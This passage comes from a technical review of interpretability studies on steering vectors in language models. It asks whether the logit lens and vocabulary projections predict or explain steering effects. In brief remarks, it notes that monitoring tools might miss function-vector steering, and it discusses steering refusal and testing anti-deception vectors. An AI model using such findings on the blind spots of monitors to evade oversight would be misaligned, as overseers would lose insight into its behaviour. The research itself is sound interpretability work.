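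Nadaf interprets the distance between the two layers as evidence that a function vector encodes a process that takes many layers to carry out, such as "give the antonym", and not a finished answer. This is plausible, because a vector that works by changing what later layers do has to be added before those layers. But the lens also tends to find answers late in runs without steering, as nostalgebraist saw with GPT-2, so some distance would be likely whatever the vector encodes.

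The two layers also come from different runs, the best injection layer from runs with the vector and the first readable layer from runs without it. Suppose a plural vector added at layer 8 made the answer readable by layer 12. The distance by Nadaf's measure would still be 16 layers, because the answer would become readable only at layer 24 in the unsteered run. So the median of 12 layers does not measure how long a steering vector's effect stays hidden from the lens.

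### What the model would have answered without the vector

The same problem affects most of the other steering-only cases. The table compares the lens scores with how often each model answered bare prompts correctly.

| Model | Task | Accuracy without steering | Lens score | Steering, best template | Steering, average template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | Capitals | 0.08 | 0.056 | 0.88 | 0.665 |
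| Llama base | Hypernyms | 0.04 | 0.023 | 0.40 | 0.085 |
| Llama base | Object colours | 0.03 | 0.024 | 0.48 | 0.357 |
| Llama base | First letter | 0.17 | 0.000 | 0.46 | 0.357 |
| Llama instruct | First letter | 0.27 | 0.047 | 0.96 | 0.777 |
| Gemma instruct | First letter | 0.41 | 0.081 | 1.00 | 0.748 |
| Gemma instruct | Object colours | 0.06 | 0.059 | 0.90 | 0.575 |
| Mistral instruct | Capitals | 0.02 | 0.056 | 0.54 | 0.265 |
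| Mistral instruct | Object colours | 0.02 | 0.071 | 0.88 | 0.688 |
| Mistral instruct | Synonyms | 0.09 | 0.091 | 0.44 | 0.367 |

In seven of the ten cases, the unsteered model's accuracy and the lens score were both below 10%, and the two were often close. The other three cases all come from the first-letter task, which has its own scoring problems.

Nadaf's full results show the same pattern. Leaving out the sentiment task, the unsteered model was right at least 10% of the time in 42 of 66 cases, and the lens crossed the threshold in 39 of those 42. The three exceptions are again the first-letter cases in the table.

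The lens can still succeed when the model's accuracy is low, though. In the remaining 24 cases, the unsteered model was right less than 10% of the time, but the lens still crossed the threshold in 16. For instance, base Gemma named the right colour for 9% of objects, while the lens had the right colour in its top ten for 73%. Counting the top ten raises the lens's score here because the colour task has only about eight possible answers, so a model that is merely inclined to name some colour could have most of them in its top ten.

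The lens still failed in the seven cases as a way to predict whether steering could work. On base Llama, an unsteered reading gave almost no sign that a single vector could make the model name most capitals, and it would have been wrong to conclude from the lens that the model didn't know them. This result contradicts Nadaf's initial hypothesis.

The comparison does not show that the lens misses steering while it is happening. The evidence for Nadaf's warning that monitoring tools could miss function vectors therefore has to come from the paper's separate readings of steered runs.

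### Different rules for a correct answer

Steering and the lens were also scored differently. Steering counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in up to five generated tokens (ten for the sentiment task, three for first letters), while the lens score depended only on the answer's first token at the last position of the prompt.

Both scoring rules are lenient. The steering score allows the model to begin with something else, such as a quotation mark or "the word". The lens score counts any rank in the top ten as a success, even if the model would never have produced that token.

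The difference matters for Spanish translations on base Llama, where the unsteered model's accuracy was 0.56 but the best lens score was 0.42. Under the same scoring rule, the lens score would be at least as high as the accuracy, because whenever the model's first choice is the first token of the right answer, that token is also in the top ten at the last layer. At least a quarter of the correct answers must therefore have begun with a token that the lens score didn't count. The gap is larger on the instruction-tuned Gemma, where the accuracy was 0.62 and the best lens score was 0.307.

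In the seven cases with low unsteered accuracy, the more flexible rule also found few correct answers, so how the answers began doesn't explain the lens's failure.

The first-letter task is different because a single letter can easily appear by accident. Three tokens might contain ten or more letters, and an ordinary English phrase of ten letters has roughly an even chance of containing an "s". A model asked for the first letter of "sun" could therefore write something irrelevant and still be scored as correct. This assumes that the check ignores case, which seems likely because Nadaf marks only the upper-case task as case-sensitive.

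Accidental matches could explain some baseline results that look odd. Adding five worked examples lowered accuracy from 0.41 to 0.15 on the instruction-tuned Gemma and from 0.45 to 0.36 on base Gemma, although examples ought to make the task easier. A model without examples may write more words, which would create more chances for a match. Accidental matches are much less likely to explain the steering scores of 0.96 on the instruction-tuned Llama and 1.00 on the instruction-tuned Gemma, so steering probably did work there.

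A separate problem with the lens score for this task is that Nadaf searched for "A" without a leading space. Language models usually treat "A" and " A" as different tokens, and after a prompt ending in "is", a model would normally produce " A". If it ranked " A" first and "A" far below, the lens would have found the answer, but Nadaf's score would still be zero. This may well explain the 0.000 on base Llama and the low scores on the other two models. Counting either token as correct would settle the question.

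### The best template and the average

The paper counts steering as successful if its average accuracy over the eight templates is above 0.10. However, the counts in the two-by-two table and the headline figures are consistent with using the best template for each task instead of the average. For capitals on base Llama, accuracy ranges from 0.22 with the template "France's capital city is" to 0.88 with "country_capital: France →", and the average is 0.665.

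The result for hypernyms on base Llama depends entirely on this choice. The template "hypernym(dog) =" reached 0.40, while the other seven reached at most 0.14 and one of them scored zero. The average across all eight is 0.085, which is below the threshold, and even with five worked examples the model scored only 0.09. The two-by-two table still lists this as a case where steering succeeds.

Using the averages for steering changes the table as follows:

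| Result | Best template | Average template |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 58 | 53 |
| Only steering succeeds | 10 | 9 |
| Only the lens succeeds | 3 | 8 |
| Neither succeeds | 1 | 2 |

When steering scores are averaged over the eight templates, the two kinds of mismatch are almost equally common. But this recount favours the lens, because the lens scores still seem to come from the best template. Each of the 72 lens scores equals a whole number of questions divided by the number of questions in the task, such as 5 out of 90. Scores from a single template would always have this form, but averages over eight templates would rarely all have it. A fair recount would need averages for both methods.

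Comparing steering and the lens on their best templates isn't entirely even either. Both scores are the highest over templates and layers, but the steering score is also the highest over at least eight strengths, so it is chosen from many more attempts. Each attempt uses only 50 prompts, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. This matters most near the threshold. Reversing words on base Llama counts as a steering success with 6 correct answers out of 50 (0.12) on its best template, while the average over templates is 0.028.

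The larger effects still hold. Even the average template raises accuracy for capitals on base Llama from 0.08 to 0.665, and for object colours on the instruction-tuned Mistral from 0.02 to 0.688. But someone using one of these vectors may not get the best figure. Fan, Cheng and colleagues note in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) that whether steering works depends heavily on the prompt, the concept, the model and the settings, and finding a combination that works usually takes an extensive search.

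## Why does another study find that the logit lens predicts where steering works?

To replace that search, Billa applied the logit lens to the unsteered model and used the result to predict which concepts a vector can steer, and at which layer. The predictions correlated strongly with the effects Billa then measured. This seems to contradict Nadaf, whose vectors steered models on several tasks where the lens showed almost nothing.

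The findings conflict mostly on which layers steering works from. Billa could steer factual answers only from late layers, while Nadaf got some of the best results from early ones. A likely reason is that Billa used answer vectors and Nadaf used function vectors, but neither paper compares the two kinds of vector directly.

### How the prediction works

Billa's main measure is the share of prompts for which the lens ranks the correct answer first. With $t_i$ for the correct token on prompt $i$, the lens accuracy at layer $\ell$ is

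$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{top token of lens}(h_\ell^{(i)}) = t_i\big]$$

This is stricter than Nadaf's score, which accepts any rank in the top ten. To test the prediction, Billa compared it at each layer with an answer vector's steering effect, which is the rise in the target token's probability.

Billa tested the choice of layer on five broad families of prompts: arithmetic, geography, sequences such as weekdays, word changes such as opposites, and analogies. To compare concepts, Billa wrote 25 narrower families, each with two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "solid" and "liquid". Each family has about 22 items per answer and uses consistent templates.

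The narrower families were necessary because the broad ones differ in too many ways, including format and number of answers. Comparing steerability across the broad families gave a correlation of only 0.18, not statistically significant. The strong results therefore apply to concepts tested with very similar prompts.

### Which concepts can be steered?

For each two-answer family, Billa took the highest lens accuracy at any layer and the largest steering effect at any layer. On Gemma-2-2B, lens accuracy peaked at 0.411 for continents, and steering raised the target's probability by up to 0.198. For the family whose answers are "ancient" and "modern", both numbers were zero.

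Across 23 or 24 concept families, the rank correlation between lens accuracy and the effect of steering was between 0.86 and 0.91 on five models (1 means the two orderings agree perfectly, and 0 means no agreement). But half of the 24 families on Gemma had a lens accuracy below 0.1, and steering never raised their targets by more than 0.024. A cluster of families near zero on both measures can produce a high correlation even if lens accuracy is a poor predictor of steering for the rest. Billa calls this a floor effect and also gives the correlations without those families.

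| Model | All two-answer families | Lens accuracy above 0.1 only | Families left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.86 | 0.50 | 9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 | 0.52 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.86 | 0.93 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 0.86 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.91 | 0.84 | 14 |

With so few families left, the correlations for Pythia and Gemma aren't statistically significant. Billa describes the relationship as weaker on smaller models, but the smallest model in the table has the highest correlation. On Pythia and Gemma, the lens separates concepts for which steering hardly works from the others, but it may not rank the others reliably.

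It's also unclear what lens accuracy measures in these families. A lens that always ranked "Europe" first would be right for about half the continent prompts without distinguishing Europe from Asia. No family on Gemma has a lens accuracy above 0.5, so a high score could mean only that the prompts make one of the two words a natural continuation.

Lens accuracy on Gemma predicts steering effects on Llama with a correlation of 0.88, almost as well as Llama's own lens accuracy does. Billa suggests using this to screen concepts on a small model that takes little compute to run. The correlation across models would also make sense if much of the signal came from how the prompts are worded, since the wording is the same for every model.

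The model's accuracy without steering would be an even simpler predictor. Nadaf found correlations of 0.73 to 0.87 between accuracy on bare prompts and steering success. Billa doesn't report how well this accuracy predicts steering success on the two-answer families, so we can't tell how much the lens adds.

### Which layer should the vector go into?

On Gemma-2-2B, lens accuracy was zero from layer 0 to layer 15 for all five broad families and then rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering followed a similar pattern. At layer 13, in the middle of the model, steering raised the target's probability by 0.006 for arithmetic and had no measurable effect on the other four families.

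Across experiments, Billa reports correlations of 0.63 to 0.92 between a layer's lens accuracy and its steering effect. Both rise with depth, so they would correlate even if they were otherwise unrelated. Billa therefore calculated a partial correlation that controls for layer number. It was 0.51 over all five families on Gemma. For geography alone it was 0.37, which is not statistically significant.

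This adjustment removes only a straight-line trend, so two unrelated quantities that both stay at zero until layer 18 and then rise would still correlate. Billa also reports that, among layers where lens accuracy is above zero, accuracy still tracks the steering effect while depth alone doesn't. That is better evidence for the lens, but the paper gives no figures for this result.

Always steering at the second-to-last layer would have worked as well as using the lens for sequences, word changes and analogies, because that was the layer chosen using the lens in all three cases. The lens did better for arithmetic and geography, where this fixed rule reached 92% and 79% of the best possible effect. Still, most of the benefit on this model comes from steering late.

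Billa also tested steering on generated text. The test took 20 prompts whose answer is "Paris" and 20 whose answer is "London", built a vector from the difference between the two sets, and added it to the London prompts. Adding the vector at layer 22 of Gemma made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Adding it at layer 13 left the completion unchanged. In OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, steering likewise worked at layer 13, where lens accuracy peaked at 0.60, but not at layer 8, where lens accuracy was zero.

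These completions show that the gain in probability can change whole sentences. But the comparison includes only the middle layer and the layer chosen with the lens, so another late layer might have worked just as well.

### The lens readings at the last layer

Billa numbers Gemma's 26 layers from 0 to 25. After layer 25, the lens performs the same calculation as the model, so its accuracy has to equal the model's. For geography, the paper reports a lens accuracy of 28% at that layer, although the model answers 60.1% of the prompts correctly. The lens finds the answer for only 47% of the prompts the model gets right, when it should find all of them. On a Qwen model, the lens's last-layer accuracy for geography is 0.2%.

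Billa attributes the drop on Qwen to a mismatch between the final normalisation and the vectors it receives, partly because a tuned lens removes the drop. Such a mismatch can occur at earlier layers, but it can't explain a drop at the last layer, which the final normalisation was trained for. For Gemma, where the tuned lens doesn't help, Billa suggests that the last layer represents information differently. That can't explain the drop either, because the model reads its answer from the same vector with the same unembedding.

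An error in the measurement is more likely. The vector may have been normalised twice, which is an easy mistake because some widely used software returns the last layer's vector with the final normalisation already applied. Normalisation rescales the whole vector and also multiplies each number by its own trained factor. Suppose the vector is $(4, 1)$, the factors are 0.5 and 1.5, and the two numbers are the logits of "France" and "the". Applying the factors once gives $(2, 1.5)$, so "France" ranks first. Applying them twice gives $(1, 2.25)$, so "the" ranks first.

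Results for Mamba-1.4B and RWKV-1.6B, two language models that aren't transformers, fit this explanation. Both show the same drop at the last layer. On sequences, analogies and word changes, their lens accuracy is highest at the second-to-last layer, where it exactly matches the model's accuracy. We would expect this if the entry for that layer were really the model's final vector and the last entry were the same vector after normalisation.

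None of this proves that double normalisation is the cause. Someone could check the code, which the paper links to, or compare the last-layer lens with the model's actual logits on a single prompt. The two should be identical apart from rounding.

The answer affects the rule of steering at the layer with the highest lens accuracy. A correct reading at the last layer would equal the model's accuracy, which is higher than the reported peak for four of the five families on Gemma. The rule would then select the last layer for those four. In the uncorrected results, it already selects the last layer for geography, where steering achieves 0.1% of the best possible effect. Steering reaches 100% only when Billa excludes that layer.

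The steering result at the last layer may be wrong if the vector came from activations that had already been normalised. The readings from earlier layers would be unaffected.

### Why would the lens predict steering?

Billa argues that a vector works when its own vocabulary projection favours the target token. With $C$ for the final normalisation followed by the unembedding, and $d$ for the steering vector, the paper writes

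$$C(h_\ell + d) \approx C(h_\ell) + C(d)$$

Adding $d$ should make "Paris" more likely if "Paris" has a high score in $C(d)$, but the effect is unpredictable if the high scores go to unrelated tokens. Lens accuracy is supposed to show in advance which case applies to a concept at a given layer.

The formula can't be exact, because $C(d)$ doesn't depend on the vector's length, and a very short vector would hardly change the output. The formula also covers only the direct effect, which may be a reasonable simplification at layer 22 of 26 but is much less safe at layer 4 of 32.

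The data partly support the argument. The score that $C(d)$ gives the target token correlates with the steering effect at 0.73 to 0.84 on three models. Lens accuracy correlates slightly more strongly on the same models, at 0.86 to 0.90, even though it doesn't involve the steering vector. If alignment with the output were the whole explanation, we might expect the $C(d)$ score to predict better, because it measures that alignment directly. Lens accuracy probably also reflects whether the model tends to give that kind of answer.

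From this argument, Billa derives three regimes, using a small trained network, the residual probe, to detect information that the lens doesn't show:

- **The probe finds little.** The concept isn't in the residual stream yet, so no steering method can work at that layer.
- **The probe finds the answer but the lens doesn't.** The information is present but doesn't line up with the unembedding. Steering with a difference of means fails, though other methods might succeed.
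- **The lens finds the answer.** Steering with a difference of means works.

Billa places the five broad families in the middle regime at layer 15 of Gemma, where the probe scores above 0.7 and the lens scores zero. Billa suggests that sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features, could steer concepts in this regime, but doesn't test this.

Refusal doesn't fit this scheme easily. Billa could steer refusal from the middle layer of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and attributes this to how well activations there separate harmful from harmless prompts (0.988). But good separation didn't predict where steering worked for factual answers. On the five broad families, a trained linear classifier distinguished target prompts from the others with over 93% accuracy at every layer. For sequences, steering at that classifier's best layer raised the target's probability by only 0.004,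 compared with 0.350 at the best layer overall.

### Parity and gender

Billa names two families where lens accuracy was moderate but steering did little. One is parity, where the answer is "even" or "odd". Lens accuracy on Gemma reached 0.265, but steering raised the target by less than 0.01. "Odd" ranks 13,440th in the vector's projection, so the vector doesn't point towards the target.

The vector is also unusually short, with a length of 13.9 compared with 112.5 for continents, so the model's activations for even and odd numbers evidently differ little on average. This could happen if the model tended to answer "even" for every number, which would also explain how the lens could be right about a quarter of the time.

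For gender, the vector does point towards the target "she". Billa reports a lens accuracy of 0.50 but an effect of only 0.012, and explains that "she" already had a probability of about 0.4, which left little room for it to rise. But it could still have risen by 0.6, and no two-answer family on Gemma rose by more than 0.2. The paper's full list of families instead gives gender an effect of 0.151, the third largest of the 24, and if that figure is right, gender isn't an exception.

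The family with the answers "plant" and "animal" is a clearer exception in the same list. It has the second-highest lens accuracy, 0.489, but steering raised the target by only 0.038.

### Where the two papers conflict

Billa advises against steering with a difference of means if lens accuracy stays below 0.05 at every layer. Nadaf's results for object colours on base Llama are a counterexample. The lens score stayed below that cutoff even under the more lenient top-ten rule, yet steering with the best function vector, also a difference of means, produced the right colour almost half the time.

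The papers' results agree more closely on which tasks steer well. Without the sentiment task, Nadaf's lens scores and best steering scores have a positive rank correlation on all six models, from about 0.30 on base Gemma to 0.85 on base Llama. So even for function vectors, tasks with higher lens scores tend to steer better, though not reliably enough to set a cutoff.

The disagreement about layers is sharper, and it appears on a model that both papers used, Llama 3.1 8B.

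| | Billa | Nadaf |
|---|---|---|
| The vector is the difference between | prompts with one answer and prompts with other answers | questions with worked examples and the same questions without them |
| Steering succeeds if | one target token becomes more likely | each question gets its own correct answer |
| Strength | the vector's own length | the best of at least eight strengths |
| Geography on Llama 3.1 8B | effect rises with lens accuracy, which peaks at layer 25 | best layer for capitals averages 6.5 |

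In Billa's experiments on this model, lens accuracy is zero for roughly the first 70 to 80% of the layers. For geography, lens accuracy correlates with the steering effect across layers at 0.93. Nadaf's best layers for capitals are well within the range where Billa finds zero accuracy.

### Answer vectors and function vectors may need different layers

The two kinds of vector have different jobs, which could explain the disagreement. This is an inference, as neither paper tests it.

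An answer vector has to supply the answer itself. Suppose someone adds a "Paris" vector at the last token of "The capital of England is". If they add it at an early layer, later layers can still retrieve "London" from the token "England" and add it to the residual stream, where it competes with the vector. If they add the vector after that retrieval, "London" competes with it less, and the vector can encode "Paris" in the form that the unembedding converts to logits. Late layers should therefore work best, and these are also the layers where the lens can decode the answer.

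A function vector for capital cities relies on later layers to retrieve the right city, so it needs to be added before those layers. The logit lens may not show the answer at that point because the model hasn't retrieved it yet.

Each kind of vector would also fail the other paper's test at any layer. A vector that made the model answer "Paris" to every question would get at most one of Nadaf's 50 test questions right. A perfect capitals vector would leave "Paris" unlikely for every country except France, so Billa's measure would show no improvement.

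Refusal steering offers some support for this explanation, since it changes what the model does rather than which fact it gives, and Billa could steer refusal from the middle of the network. But steering strength could also explain why the two studies' results differ. If the difference between two groups of prompts is small in early layers, adding it without rescaling may have almost no effect. Nadaf searched over strengths, which could reveal effects that Billa would have missed.

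A direct test would build both kinds of vector from the same questions about capitals, on the same models. It would add each vector at the last token of the prompt, one layer at a time, using the same range of strengths relative to the norm of the residual stream. The score would be the rise in probability of the intended answer, which is "Paris" on every question for the answer vector and each country's own capital for the function vector.

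If the explanation is right, the function vector should work best at earlier layers than the answer vector, and lens accuracy should predict the best layer only for the answer vector. If both vectors work best at the same layers, the conflict must come from something else, such as the steering strengths or the prompts.

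## Does the steering vector itself translate into recognisable words?

Steering vectors added just before the output, and those for a topic or an emotion, often project to words that make sense. Some function vectors project to typical answers for their task, while others project to fragments of words. A function vector that projects to fragments can still steer a model very well.

People quickly check a new steering vector by looking at the words it projects to. If a vector meant to express surprise projects to "suddenly" and "shocking", this suggests that the extraction worked, but it is weaker evidence than it appears.

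### What the vector reading leaves out

Nadaf looks at the 50 highest-ranked tokens in each vector's projection. The final normalisation is the weak point of this procedure, because training fitted it to whole residual streams, and a steering vector is usually a difference between two of them.

Gupta (2026), in *Liar, Liar*, a self-published paper, writes out the derivative of root-mean-square normalisation. With it, we can compare the vector reading with the direct effect. If the final residual stream is $h$, adding a small vector $v$ changes the logits directly by about

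$$\Delta \text{logits} \approx \frac{1}{\sigma(h)}\, W_U(\gamma \odot v) \;-\; \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert h \rVert^2}\, \text{logits}(h)$$

Here $\sigma(h)$ is the typical size of the numbers in $h$, and $\gamma$ is the list of trained factors by which the normalisation multiplies each number. The vector reading ranks tokens by $W_U(\gamma \odot v)$, so it includes only the first term.

The second term depends on the prompt and cancels any part of $v$ parallel to the residual stream $h$. If $v$ points in the same direction as $h$, adding it only makes $h$ longer. The normalisation removes the extra length, so no logit changes. The vector reading would still list the tokens the model already favoured as if $v$ promoted them.

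The list of words doesn't depend on the vector's length, so a tiny difference between two sets of prompts, which might be mostly noise, gives as definite a list as a large one.

Older models such as GPT-J use layer normalisation, which also adds a trained offset. This offset would cancel out if we subtracted one run's logits from another's. When we project a steering vector directly onto the vocabulary, the offset remains and pushes every vector's list of top tokens towards the same tokens.

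Some researchers leave out the normalisation, including the factors in $\gamma$. This can change which tokens rank highest, so two studies could get different words from the same vector.

### Function vectors project to types of answers, or to fragments

Todd and colleagues projected GPT-J's function vectors for six tasks onto the vocabulary.

| Task | Highest-ranked tokens |
|---|---|
| Capitals | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London, Madrid |
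| Plurals | cards, stocks, helmets, items, phones |
| Past tenses | received, changed, killed, answered, Changed |
| Capitalising a word | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter, Actor, Container |
| Antonyms | lesser, counterpart, wrong, negate, destroy |
| English to French | fragments such as "masc" and "embr" |

Four of the vectors project to the right type of answer. The antonym vector projects to words about opposition, and the French vector projects to nonsense. The capitals vector could show at most a list of capitals, because the same vector has to work for both France and Japan.

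Nadaf found far fewer sensible words. Vectors for past tenses, plurals and Spanish translations steered with accuracy above 0.90, yet their top tokens included fragments such as "deo" and "aday". On average, fewer than two of the top 50 tokens were correct answers (0.3% to 3.5%, depending on the model).

Nadaf presents this as replicating an observation by Todd and colleagues, but most of the vectors in that earlier paper did project to sensible words. Part of the disagreement could come from the scoring. Nadaf counts a token as correct only if it answers one of the task's questions, so "helmets" would count only if "helmet" was one of those questions. Strict scoring can't explain the fragments, though.

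How the two vectors are built may matter more. Nadaf's difference of means keeps incidental differences between the two sets of prompts, such as length and format. Todd and colleagues' sum over ten attention heads probably leaves out much of this. The models also differ, so settling the question would require testing both methods on the same model.

Nadaf also tried a version of the tuned lens on the vectors, but the average share of correct tokens rose only from 1.8% to 2.3%. The tuned lens, like the final normalisation, learns its corrections from whole activations, so it may not suit difference vectors either.

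The first-letter task is a partial exception. On base Llama, about 82% of the tokens in the vector's projection were single characters, though not the correct letters. As with capitals, the same vector is used for every word, so its projection can at best show that the answer should be a letter.

It's less clear why these characters didn't count as correct. A letter should count under Nadaf's definition if it is right for some word in the task. If 82% of the tokens had counted, this task alone would have raised base Llama's average over twelve tasks to almost 7%, about twice the highest average for any model. Perhaps many of the characters were digits, lower-case letters or letters from other alphabets.

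Letting some later layers process the vector can make its purpose easier to recognise. *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors* (2026) describes a decoder that runs a function vector through the layer after the injection point and then the last layer, using activations from a blank prompt. The decoder's top five tokens for antonyms include "opposite". The paper also reports that the plurals vector gives "plural" after further training, but not before. These tokens name the task instead of listing possible answers. However, the method includes part of the indirect effect, so it is no longer a reading of the vector alone.

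### Can the top words rebuild the vector?

If a vector worked by promoting the words at the top of its projection, a new vector that gave those words the same probabilities should work too. Todd and colleagues tested this by searching for a vector whose projection matched the original's probabilities for its top 100 tokens, then steering with it. In a second version, they matched the probabilities of all 50,000 or so tokens. The table shows the accuracy on prompts without examples.

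| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| Capitalising a word | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Plurals | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tenses | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |

The top 100 tokens reproduced much of the effect for capitals and about half of it for plurals. On the other four tasks, accuracy fell to roughly GPT-J's level without a vector.

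The French result is the most revealing. The rebuilt vector matched the original's top 100 probabilities almost perfectly, so nobody could tell the two apart by reading those words. Yet it steered with an accuracy of only 4.8%, compared with 44.7% for the original. Matching all the tokens brought accuracy back to 42.0%. The projection therefore contained nearly all the information needed for steering, but it was spread over tens of thousands of small scores that no person would read.

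Gupta gives a proof that helps explain this. The unembedding has many more rows than columns, and if its columns are independent, only the zero vector leaves every logit unchanged. The full set of logits therefore determines the vector, apart from whatever the normalisation discards. So an unreadable vector still changes the logits, but its highest-ranked tokens are a poor summary of the changes.

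The rebuilding was imperfect. For capitals, matching all tokens worked worse than matching the top 100, although it used more information. Results also varied widely between runs, with margins of 18.5 and 15.1 points for the two rebuilt capitals vectors. One cause could be the original vector's length, which the projection doesn't show. Unless the search fixed the length separately, a rebuilt vector might have pointed in a good direction but been too short or too long to steer well.

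*AlgoTrace* (2025) applies the top-100 test to vectors for basic reasoning steps. The rebuilt vectors had a smaller effect than the originals in almost all cases, so the result isn't limited to tasks with one-word answers.

### A backtracking vector that doesn't say "wait"

Reasoning models sometimes stop partway through a solution, write "Wait" and try a different approach. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies a vector that makes DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B do this more often. To compute it, the researchers averaged activations at positions roughly 8 to 13 tokens before the model backtracked and subtracted the average over ordinary positions.

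Ward and colleagues tested the simplest explanation, that the vector raises the score of "Wait". They multiplied the vector by the unembedding, without the normalisation, and averaged the scores of tokens containing "wait" or "but". The vector from layer 10, where steering worked best, had no significant positive score. Vectors from later layers did, but they steered less well.

The average may understate the effect on "Wait", because if "tokens containing 'but'" is meant literally, it includes "button" and "attribute", which have nothing to do with backtracking. But including them would dilute the scores at every layer, so it doesn't easily explain why only the later vectors were readable.

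Ward and colleagues also took the vector from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, from which the reasoning model was made. Adding this vector caused backtracking in the reasoning model but not in the base model. Since the vector was the same, the difference most likely comes from how the later layers respond to it, which no one could learn by examining the vector alone.

Random noise also made the reasoning model write "Wait" somewhat more often, but the backtracking vector had a clearly larger effect. Ward and colleagues tested only one reasoning model, and they describe their results as an existence proof, not a full account of backtracking.

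### Vectors that do translate into words

Sinii and colleagues found a much closer match between the words a vector translates into and its effect. The reasoning vector they trained for the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B has "To" as its top token, with a cosine similarity of 0.37. If the unembedding rows pointed in independent directions, a random vector's best match among the model's roughly 150,000 tokens would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.07. During generation, the vector raised the probability of "To" mainly at the first token of the answer, where a model might write "To solve this problem".

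Sinii and colleagues then removed the vector and appended "To" to each prompt. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. This confirmed that the reading had identified most of what the vector did.

On the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the steering vector's top tokens were variants of "Step" and "final", and the highest cosine similarity was 0.12, not far above chance. Adding "Step" to the prompt still improved the model's accuracy, and the prefix worked better than the vector when the model always chose its most likely token.

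Emotion vectors can be readable much earlier in a model. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and also ran steering experiments. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the extraction on the base Gemma 2 27B model, using 205,200 stories written by Claude. Hollowell computed each vector as the average activation over stories about one emotion minus the average over all emotions, then removed the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral conversations.

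The vectors' projections become legible at around layers 22 to 26 of 46, although they are noisier and more multilingual than Claude's. None of the 300 sampled stories used the name of its own emotion, so the projections probably don't just reflect a word from the text. Hollowell didn't steer Gemma with these vectors, so the study doesn't show whether vectors with legible projections steer better.

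The extraction method can matter even when the layer and the concept stay the same. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods at layer 21 of two models. The paper's own method, CCS, starts with the difference between one concept's average and the average of all concepts, then keeps only directions in which examples of that concept vary more than examples of the others. The table shows the top three tokens for two concepts.

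| Method | Surprise (Gemma 2 9B) | Date-related programming (Qwen3 8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | wow, trembling, prelude | negotiations, conditions, interests |
| Principal components | disappeared, murdered, washable | conditions, interest, goals |
| CCS | suddenly, shocking, unexpectedly | =datetime, _utc, .strftime |

Odd words can suggest that a vector contains something unintended. In a separate experiment, Xenos and colleagues built sets of examples in which about 90% came from a single topic. A vector based only on averages had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the direction for that topic, and its steering score fell by 46%. For CCS, the similarity was 0.071 and the score fell by only 12%. "Negotiations" may have got into the vector for date-related code in a similar way.

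But readable vectors don't always steer much better. The principal-components vector for surprise projects to "murdered" and "washable", yet this method averaged 77.5 out of 100 for steering Gemma towards seven emotions. The difference of means, whose top word for surprise is "wow", averaged 78.9, and Gemma scored 23.2 without steering. The comparison is rough because the scores cover all seven emotions and the projections cover only one. Xenos and colleagues chose the two concepts as illustrations and note that the projections don't measure how token probabilities change during generation.

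### Removing the readable part

We can't tell from a projection alone how much of a vector's effect comes from the words it promotes. To find out, researchers can block either the direct or the indirect effect and measure how much steering is left.

Adding the vector at a late layer keeps its direct effect but removes most of its indirect effect. Todd and colleagues found that the same function vectors worked when added at early and middle layers, but much less well at late ones. If promoting the right words were enough, the vectors should have kept working at late layers.

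Sinii and colleagues similarly tested a vector trained for Qwen's second-to-last layer. When they added it after the final layer, where neither attention nor the MLP could process it, its gain shrank to about that of the last-layer vector. When they added it between the final layer's attention and MLP, it kept more than half of its original gain. When the MLP could process it, the vector also promoted words such as "calculations" over "solution", as well as symbols that start Python comments.

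The removal test works the other way round, by deleting the direct effect on chosen words. Gupta proposes it for vectors that make a model less deceptive:

1. Choose words closely related to the behaviour, such as "lie", "trick", "true" and "honest".
2. For each word, find the direction in the residual stream that changes its logit, taking the normalisation into account. These directions form the rows of a matrix $A$.
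3. Remove everything in the steering vector that lies along any combination of these directions: $v_\perp = v - A^{+}A\,v$, where $A^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $A$.
4. Steer with $v_\perp$ and divide its effect by the effect of the original vector.

A ratio near 1 means that steering hardly needed the part that was removed, the direct push on those words, while a ratio near 0 means that steering depended on it.

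In the earlier model with three numbers, suppose the steering vector is $(1, 0, 2)$. It raises the logit of "Paris" by 1 directly, and the later layer adds another 4.5. Removing the "Paris" direction leaves $(0, 0, 2)$, which still raises the logit by 4.5 through the later layer. The ratio of the remaining effect to the full effect is $4.5 / 5.5$, or 0.82.

A high ratio is easier to interpret than a low one. If steering survives, it can't have depended on a direct push towards the chosen words, though it could still work through synonyms missing from the list. If steering disappears, later layers might have been using the deleted directions too. Removing those directions also shortens the vector, which could itself weaken steering. Steering with the original vector, shortened to the same length, would be a useful control.

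Gupta leaves the experiments to a separate plan, so the paper proposes a method but gives no evidence about deception vectors. The closest completed test is by Todd and colleagues, who rebuilt vectors to preserve only the top words in the projection. For most tasks, those words were not enough to reproduce the original vector's effect.

### Which vectors can we expect to read?

Later layers generally give more readable vectors. The backtracking and emotion studies both show this while keeping the behaviour or concept the same.

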